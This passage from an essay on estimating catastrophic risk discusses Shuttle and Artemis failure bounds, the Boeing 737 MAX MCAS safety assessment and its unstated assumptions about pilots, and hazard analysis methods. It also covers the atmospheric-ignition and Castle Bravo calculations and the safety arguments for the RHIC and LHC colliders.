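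or about 1 in 600. The record of incidents supplies the first two numbers. The third is the hardest to estimate, because it concerns how bad unfamiliar failures will be.

### When there is no stable record

Both the zero-failure bound and the Good-Turing estimate require repeated trials of a system that stays much the same. The Shuttle only partly met this condition. Hamlin found that its risk changed in steps, with little improvement over the first 25 flights and large reductions only after events such as the two accidents. NASA also changed how it applied foam to the external tank to avoid using Freon, and Benjamin and colleagues report that this led to more debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80 percent. A bound calculated from flights before that change would not have applied to the flights after it.

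Launch conditions can change even when the design stays the same. NASA's slides record O-ring damage on flights at 75 and 58 degrees Fahrenheit and the failure of Challenger's joint at 28 degrees or below. The 24 earlier flights repeatedly tested the Shuttle, but never in a launch that cold.

With fewer flights, the bound soon becomes useless. It is 95 percent after a single success and 100 percent before the first flight. In March 2026, NASA was preparing to send four astronauts around the moon on Artemis II, only the second flight of its new rocket. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that officials declined to give a probability because they had so little data. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said that new rockets had failed on about half of their first flights, and that a program launching regularly might expect a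 failure rate of 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between these two rates, which differ by a factor of 25.

Even the first of those figures depends on which rockets one counts. Of the 19 systems that Benjamin and colleagues studied, 5 (about a quarter) failed on their first launch. Honeycutt was also wary of NASA's models, which ranked tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest danger to human spaceflight, although the damage that destroyed Challenger and Columbia happened during launch.

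NASA could use the record of other rockets. A catastrophe that has never happened, and would happen only once, has no earlier trials or comparable fleet to provide such a record. Near misses, such as false alarms of a nuclear attack, cannot replace that record, because the weapons and the people controlling them change between incidents. Humanity's survival so far is biased evidence, because nobody could have observed human extinction.

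## The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

Airlines had flown the Boeing 737 for half a century, so it had the long record that a new rocket lacks. That record did not cover the 737 MAX, a changed version that Boeing began delivering in 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

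In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor triggered an automatic function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing's list of hazards included MCAS acting when it should not, and its engineers had rated that failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating depended on assumptions about what pilots would do.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators on the Lion Air crash, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like older 737s that pilots could switch to it without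 simulator training.

MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, whose tilt pilots adjust ("trim") so that the airplane holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from one of the airplane's two sensors.
2. If the reading was above a threshold, the computer tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.
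3. If a pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

When the angle of attack really was high, lowering the nose reduced it, and MCAS then moved the stabilizer back. But when the sensor read far too high, the reading stayed above the threshold even after the nose came down, so MCAS lowered the nose again.

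On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept trimming it back up, but then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force. The regulations allow at most 75 pounds, even briefly and with both hands.

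### Why one sensor seemed enough

In a functional hazard assessment, aircraft makers rate each possible failure of a function by severity, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Because Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight, the rules did not require a fault tree or a second sensor for it.

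KNKT estimated how often the sensor failed. About 250 MAX airplanes had flown a total of roughly 500,000 hours, each with two sensors, so one failure meant a rate of one in a million sensor-hours. That is a tenth of the rate allowed for a major failure, but ten times the rate allowed for a hazardous one. A single failure is little evidence of the true rate, however. Boeing's longer record for 737s shows 25 false stall warnings, mostly from sensor faults, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. By that record, one sensor would roughly have met even the hazardous limit.

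By either estimate, one sensor was far too unreliable if its failure could bring down the airplane. If r is the rate of false readings and q is the chance that a crew fails to cope with one, then

accident rate = r × q

With r at one in 10 million, the accident rate stays under one in a billion only if q is below 1 in 100. The safety rules left human error out of the probability calculation, so Boeing in effect set q to zero. A false reading triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. If q had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two of the three crashing would have been about 3 in 10,000. On the flight that landed safely, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the airplane was diving.

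### Assumptions that Boeing stated

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's analysis after the crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing said it had made:

- Pilots would easily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal flight controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
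- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed them.

FAA guidance often gives a pilot one second to notice a failure and three more to react. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included foreign regulators, which found no studies supporting those figures (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A 2013 NASA study of airline pilots found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

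The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was roughly right about pulling back on the column but badly wrong about diagnosing the fault. The Lion Air captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but did not use the trim switches until it had run for 10 seconds. In earlier 737s, pulling back would also have stopped the automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that feature on the MAX whenever MCAS was active. On the airplane's previous flight, which had the same fault, a different crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to work out that they should cut power to the trim motor.

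Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated MCAS activation. They decided that it was no worse than a single activation because the pilots would return the airplane to normal trim each time. That assumption failed on the Lion Air flight.

The assumption about pilot reaction time mattered more after March 2016, when Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The new design raised the limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached the old limit in about two seconds, before the guidance expected a pilot to react, but it took about nine seconds to reach the new one. The stabilizer could tilt nose-down by at most 4.2 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were now enough to use up that range, compared with seven under the old limit.

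Boeing kept the "major" rating because it considered the high-speed case worse, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed. KNKT gives two accounts of the testing that are hard to reconcile. According to one, pilots tried the larger movement in a simulator and rated it "minor", but according to the other, nobody simulated it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Boeing added the low-speed values.

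### Assumptions missing from the safety assessment

In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the fault that would make it move. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop, with nothing else wrong. But a false angle-of-attack reading, the cause on the accident flights, also disrupts other systems. On those flights, the captain's column shook continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening, and messages warned that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking may have drowned out the trim wheel.

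The tests therefore assumed that MCAS would fail on its own, although the failure that triggered it was certain to cause other alarms. The NTSB found no mention of those alarms in the part of the safety assessment it reviewed. Boeing explained that it had tested the response to unwanted MCAS movement "regardless of underlying cause". Because the tests did not include a specific cause, they left out the cause's other effects.

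The certification process also made the sensor easy to overlook. For a new version of an existing airplane, the process concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The sensor could now affect MCAS, but it had not changed and MCAS did not affect it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also look at areas "affecting a change".

A separate Boeing analysis had considered sensor faults, but only in one worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. By focusing on the supposedly worse case, the analysis missed that false readings from a single sensor had become dangerous in the MAX. The old practice of designing plants for the worst credible accident had the same flaw.

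The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked automatically and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal flight. The FAA agreed, but the two did not formally record the reasoning in their meeting minutes or discuss the possibility of a false sensor reading.

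Better evidence could have corrected the written assumptions, because a reviewer who read "pilots will trim immediately" could have asked for a test. Reviewers could not question assumptions that nobody had written down. To address both problems, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to make manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a failure. The NTSB wanted the alarm requirement to cover other airliners too, because their manufacturers could have relied on the same guidance.

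### Three ways of looking for the hazard

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component, ask how it could fail, and trace the effects. KNKT says that an FMEA would have been able to identify the single sensor as a weak point, but the rules required one only for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic. This failure was rated "major", a less severe category, so no FMEA was done, although a thorough one might have corrected the rating. Even then, an analyst who assumed that pilots would respond correctly could have traced the false reading to MCAS and still rated the failure "major".

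A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, starts with what the system is meant to do. A team takes each intended action or quantity and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "as well as". For MCAS, applying "more" to the number of activations suggests repeated nose-down commands, and "as well as" might prompt someone to ask what other alarms would sound. The team still has to work out the answers to the questions these words prompt.

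System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. Analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are dangerous when given, when missing, when badly timed, or when they last too long or end too soon. A command can be unsafe even if no component has failed. The table applies all three methods to MCAS.

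| Method | A question it prompts | What it could reveal | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | What if the sensor reads too high? | One fault triggers MCAS and several alarms | How pilots cope with them together |
| HAZOP | What if there are more nose-down commands than intended? | Repeated activations | Any deviation the team cannot picture |
| STPA | When would it be unsafe for pilots to cut power to the trim motor? | Cutting power before trimming back leaves the nose heavy | Any controller or influence missing from the diagram |

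Anyone who has read the accident reports can fill in such a table, so it doesn't show that any of the methods would have prevented the crashes. Comparative studies on other systems are better evidence, but they disagree. In *A Comparison of STPA and the ARP 4761 Safety Assessment Process*, Leveson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2014) applied STPA to an aircraft braking system that the aviation industry's guidelines use as an example. They found hazards that the example had left out, including some involving the crew and some involving software that worked as specified. But Leveson invented STPA, and an example written to teach a method is easier to improve on than a full industrial analysis.

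In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and concluded that they gave similar results. The choice of analysts may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams apply FMEA to the use of the same two antibiotics. Fewer than one in five of the failures the teams identified were on both lists.

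These studies compare lists with one another because nobody has a complete list to compare them with. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for direct evidence on whether quantitative risk assessments are accurate or useful and found very little either way. They point out that if several teams assess the same plant and get widely different answers, this can disprove a claim of accuracy, but similar answers cannot confirm it. They still believe that such assessments, done well, probably help people design safer systems. For a list of hazards, it is sensible to use at least two methods with different starting points, each applied by different people.

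### Keeping a register of assumptions

Hazard methods reveal some assumptions as a by-product, but planners and intelligence analysts have developed ways to look for them directly. James Dewar of RAND, an American research institute, describes one in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The term "load-bearing" comes from his method, in which planners also check whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

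Planners concentrate on assumptions that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. For each one, they choose signposts, which are observable warnings that the assumption is beginning to fail. They also plan shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. For MCAS, training pilots to recognize repeated activations would have been a shaping action, and comparing two sensors would have been a hedging action.

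Signposts help only if someone reports them. The captain who flew the airplane the day before the Lion Air crash reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that the speed trim system, of which MCAS was an extension, was "running to the wrong direction". He did not mention that the control column had shaken or that he had cut power to the trim motor. The manager who read his report that night treated the problem as routine, and the airplane took off again the next morning. With a published list of signposts, both of them might have known which details mattered.

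The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes the key assumptions check, a method for finding unstated assumptions. Analysts write down their conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and when it might fail. The CIA's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, in which investigators looked for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue sedan.

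A register can also rate how risky each assumption is, which the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven calls the assumption deviation risk. In *Practical implications of the new risk perspectives* (2013), he proposes judging how far reality might differ from the assumption, how likely that is, how it would affect the result, and how good the knowledge behind these judgments is. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds would have scored badly on all of these. Such ratings are still opinions, and engineers who already believe an assumption will tend to rate it as safe.

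A short register of assumptions for MCAS might have looked like this. The "major" rating or the emergency procedure depended on each of the six.

| Assumption | In the safety assessment or its guidance? | Reason for doubt before the crashes | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond within about four seconds | Yes | Airline pilots took longer in a NASA study | Slower responses in surprise simulator tests |
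| Pilots fully undo each activation | Yes | Tests had not covered repeated activations | Nose-down trim building up over several cycles |
| The high-speed case is the worst | Yes | The low-speed limit had risen to four times the original | Any further change to the limits |
| MCAS fails without other alarms | No | The same sensor affects stall, airspeed and altitude warnings | Pilots reporting those warnings with unexpected trim |
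| An unchanged sensor needs no new analysis | No | MCAS had given the sensor a new role | Any new function that uses an old sensor |
| Pilots can turn the trim wheel by hand | No | The force needed rises with speed | Pilots struggling to turn the wheel in flight |

The last row concerns the trim wheel, which pilots must turn by hand after cutting power to the trim motor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so nobody using it would have noticed how hard that could be.

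### Why no register is final

The computer scientist John McCarthy had the same difficulty writing everyday knowledge as logical rules. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of a rule that people can use a boat to cross a river. The rule fails if the boat leaks or the oars are missing, so the programmer adds those exceptions and then thinks of others. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The statement "a pilot who sees the trim wheel turning will stop it" has similar exceptions, since the pilot may be looking at the airspeed, may take the movement for normal, or may stop the wheel only briefly.

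McCarthy's solution was a form of reasoning that assumes nothing prevents the boat from working unless the known facts imply otherwise. People have to reason like this to get anything done, but it assumes that if no obstacle is known, none exists. An analyst who treats a list of pathways as complete makes the same assumption.

Adding "other things equal" does not solve the problem. If analysts spell out what has to be equal, they again face an endless list. If they don't, the claim becomes "pilots will respond correctly unless something stops them", which no crash could contradict. Some philosophers reply that such a claim still means something if every exception has an independent explanation, as the Lion Air crash does. That may make the claim acceptable in science, but a safety engineer needs the explanation before the airplane flies.

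A mathematical model's axioms are finite and all written down, but the claim that the model describes a real machine also assumes that nothing outside the model matters. Nobody can check that assumption item by item, so a calculation can be free of arithmetical errors and still be badly wrong. American bomb designers learned this in 1954, after wrongly treating lithium-7 as inert.

Failures do not settle the matter either. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together predict an observation O, and O does not happen, logic gives only

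not O → not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ)

At least one of them is false, but the result does not say which.

After the Lion Air crash, the false assumption could have been about pilots' knowledge, maintenance, the alarms or the design. On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and required pilots to cut power to the trim motor and leave it off. Pilots could first use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the control column, but this step was optional. The order addressed pilots' knowledge and left MCAS unchanged while Boeing worked on new software.

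Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The airplane was already trimmed nose-down, and the crew reported that trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before impact, someone seems to have turned the electric trim back on, and the flight recorder shows two brief attempts to trim the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Correcting one assumption had exposed another, that pilots could recover by hand once the electric trim was off.

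A partial register would still have been useful. Each row is an assumption to test, and testing any of the last three could have begun with one simulator run that combined a false sensor reading with realistic forces on the wheel. A register also shows when to reopen an analysis, as Boeing should have done when it raised the MCAS limit. If the regulator has a copy, people who don't share the designers' habits can add rows. Some AI developers now include tables of assumptions in their risk reports.

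The register can also show where a design relies too heavily on one kind of assumption. Five of the six rows for MCAS concern what pilots would notice or do, or the conditions they would face. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew, to see whether it could be catastrophic. It also called for critical functions to tolerate faults well enough to cope with unconfirmed assumptions.

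Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and shut off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the measured angle of attack rises, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes help whichever assumption about pilots turns out to be false, including some that nobody has written down. But the comparison adds a new assumption, that the two sensors will not fail in the same way at the same time. In 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at nearly the same reading during a test flight off the coast of France, and the airplane crashed.

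## Trusting one calculation, from Castle Bravo to the Large Hadron Collider

Boeing could have tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, had no safe way to test whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They had to rely on a calculation, and its conclusion was correct. In 1954, a new bomb designed at Los Alamos produced an explosion more than twice as large as its designers had calculated.

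### Two calculations at Los Alamos

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough, these reactions might heat the next layer of air, and then the next, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the case against this in report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded.

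They reasoned that the fire could spread only if each newly heated layer gained more energy from nuclear reactions than it lost. Very hot air loses energy fast, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding air. The gain was harder to calculate, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another. The three physicists assumed that nearly every pair that touched would react, which meant treating the reaction as more than ten times as likely as any reaction measured between nitrogen and neutrons or alpha particles. They also chose the more dangerous value for other quantities they were unsure of.

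Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far larger bomb than any then planned, and radiation would have carried off even more energy from a fireball that large.

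Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. They also called for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

They gave no probability of disaster, but a number circulated anyway. In a magazine interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off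 the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. *Probing the Improbable*, by the Oxford researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), gives a wider forecast of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was still nearly twice the top of that range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

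The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of these weapons, most of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be essentially inert. But fast neutrons from the fusion reactions broke lithium-7 nuclei into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen and an excellent fusion fuel. The bomb in effect carried much more fuel than its designers had counted.

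### Could anyone have told them apart?

The two calculations came from the same laboratory, concerned obvious dangers, and depended on how readily certain nuclei would react. A reviewer who judged each by the skill of the people who made it would have trusted both.

The physicists treated what they did not know differently in the two calculations. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could exaggerate the reaction rate and check whether the conclusion still held. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, and they treated lithium-7 as inert, which set its contribution to zero, the lowest possible value. An underestimate was the wrong error to risk when deciding how far away the islanders and ships should be. Even without knowing whether lithium-7 would react, a reviewer could have asked how large the explosion would be if it reacted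 as readily as physics allowed.

To ask this, the reviewer would have had to notice that "lithium-7 is inert" was an assumption, and people seldom write down what seems obvious to them. LA-602 was also less secure than its success suggests. It covered a particular set of reactions and a simple way for the fire to spread, and its smallest margin, 1.6, was less than the factor by which the Bravo forecast was wrong. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1.6 was calculated using deliberately pessimistic assumptions and applied to a temperature no planned bomb could reach. Someone reading both calculations beforehand would have had good reason to trust LA-602 more, but could not have been certain that it contained no mistake.

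### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn that remaining doubt into a number. They imagine a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, and the report's authors cannot fully allow for the possibility that they have made a mistake. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

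P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument, which is all the report provides. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table keeps the two guesses about flaws fixed and changes only the probability in the report.

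| Probability in the report | Probability allowing for a flaw | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 99.9999% |

The correction is trivial for an ordinary risk, but when the risk is very small, the report's figure hardly matters, and more precise calculations cannot bring the total below one in a million. The second term is like the unlisted risk in a sum of pathways, but it covers more, because an argument can be wrong even if its list of pathways is complete.

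*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, told a conference in Oxford that the probability of a black hole disaster at its new collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. This can be the total probability only if the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a trillion trillion, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000 trillion, and nobody has a long enough record of sound arguments to justify that figure.

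### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newton's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, using its position, speed and mass, and leaves out whatever the analysts think they can ignore, such as the pull of distant planets. The calculations give its path. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is not exactly true, but it predicts most asteroids' paths very well.

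If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculations are all right, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the chance that the theory is inadequate is 1 in 10,000, and the chances of an inadequate model and a mistaken calculation are 1 in 1,000 each, the chance of at least one flaw is about 0.2 percent. Ord and colleagues prefer this three-part division into theory, model and calculation to the usual one between parameter and model uncertainty, which leaves out programming mistakes and false background theories.

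Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, which left out a reaction that the theory allowed. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a calculation error, a mix-up of units. Ord and colleagues' example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He calculated it from the flow of heat inside the planet, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A physicist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a modeling error. Failures of theory are the closest of the three to unknown unknowns, because even a perfect reviewer at the time would have approved Kelvin's work.

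The evidence on error rates comes mostly from outside physics. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction because nobody notices them. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

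Based on figures like these, Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. Physicists probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than busy nurses do, but one argument for the safety of an American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent.

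### What cosmic rays can show

That collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, followed a few years later with much higher energies. People worried about three ways in which such a machine might destroy the Earth:

- It might create a bubble of a more stable kind of vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
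- It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself.
- It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet.

Physicists had theoretical reasons to dismiss all three, but they also had an argument that did not depend on listing the dangers. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth since it formed, some with more energy than any accelerator can provide. They reasoned that if such collisions could destroy planets, the Earth would not be here.

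CERN asked five physicists to review the safety of the LHC. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that there would be about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have already struck the Earth, which is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programs. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so the collisions there are equivalent to about a billion programs.

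As with the safe Shuttle flights, these runs give a 95 percent upper limit on the risk per LHC program. The limit is about 3 in 100,000 based on the Earth's survival and about 3 in a billion based on the Sun's. It covers even mechanisms nobody has thought of, provided that the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones.

### Slow-moving products and dense stars

A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the products of the collision fly onward at great speed, whereas a collider's two beams meet head-on and the products can be almost at rest. An electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while one made at the LHC might stay, in which case the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions would be no evidence that the LHC was safe.

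Ellis and colleagues answered this partly by pointing out that most black holes from either source would carry an electric charge, so electrical forces would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun. For neutral ones, they relied on a paper by Giddings and Mangano about white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The black hole would then consume the star in far less time than such stars have existed. Some theories of extra dimensions allow black holes that would grow too slowly for this test, but those would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

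*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop the LHC in court, describes how much this argument depended on the choice of star. Neutron stars have strong magnetic fields, which can slow incoming cosmic rays until their collisions are weaker than those at the LHC. White dwarfs also have magnetic fields, and not all of them are dense enough to trap a black hole. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs that seemed to have the right mass, magnetic field and age. By then the argument required much more than the Earth's survival, including a good understanding of those eight stars.

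### Moon rocks, supernovae and gold

The strangelet argument had needed similar repairs at RHIC. A fast strangelet might break up before doing any damage. Brookhaven's reviewers, Busza and colleagues, based their bounds on the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface from cosmic rays. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz relied on supernovae instead, arguing that strangelets made in space would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make those stars explode more often than astronomers observe.

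Kent (2000), acting as a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed assumptions that both teams needed. RHIC would collide gold with gold, but gold is rare on the Moon and among cosmic rays, so the lunar bounds depended on which other collisions could substitute for gold-gold collisions. The table gives the bounds for ten years of RHIC, with the expected deaths that Kent's method implies for a population of 6 billion.

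| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron is similar enough, at the energy of an older Brookhaven machine | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: a nucleus about as heavy as gold must hit iron, at that same energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron is similar enough, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
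| Moon: only gold-like nuclei hitting each other count | No useful bound | – |
| Supernovae: strangelets last long enough to reach a star | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

The supernova bound had gaps too. A strangelet that lasted only a second or a year could destroy the Earth if a collider made it, but one made in space would decay long before a new star formed around it. Strangelets might also become harmless when they met hydrogen in space, yet react dangerously with the heavier nuclei on Earth. Kent did not think any of this was likely, but he objected that nobody had shown it to be as unlikely as the bounds required.

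Later measurements supported one of the doubtful assumptions. Ellis and colleagues reported that RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and that the same model fitted the mix of particles from both copper and gold collisions. This made iron a more convincing substitute for gold. But the evidence came from running RHIC, so it wasn't available for the decision to switch the machine on.

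Kent also questioned what counted as a small enough risk. Busza and colleagues at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after he criticized it. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and a risk of 1 in 50 million per run would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not.

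Kent compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a limit of about one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, far below every bound in the table. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent was right that a bound of 120 expected deaths does not by itself show that an experiment is safe. As he also said, it is not evidence of danger either, because the true risk could still be zero.

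### Observer selection

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a different problem in 2005, which is that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose that natural collisions destroy 999 of every 1,000 planets like ours before intelligent life appears. Every observer would live on a surviving planet and look back on billions of years without such a catastrophe, just as they would if collisions never destroyed a planet.

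This matters most for vacuum bubbles, which would destroy the observers along with everything they could observe. The problem mostly doesn't affect the argument from white dwarfs, because human existence does not depend on the survival of eight particular stars. If black holes destroyed such stars, astronomers would still be alive to notice that they were missing.

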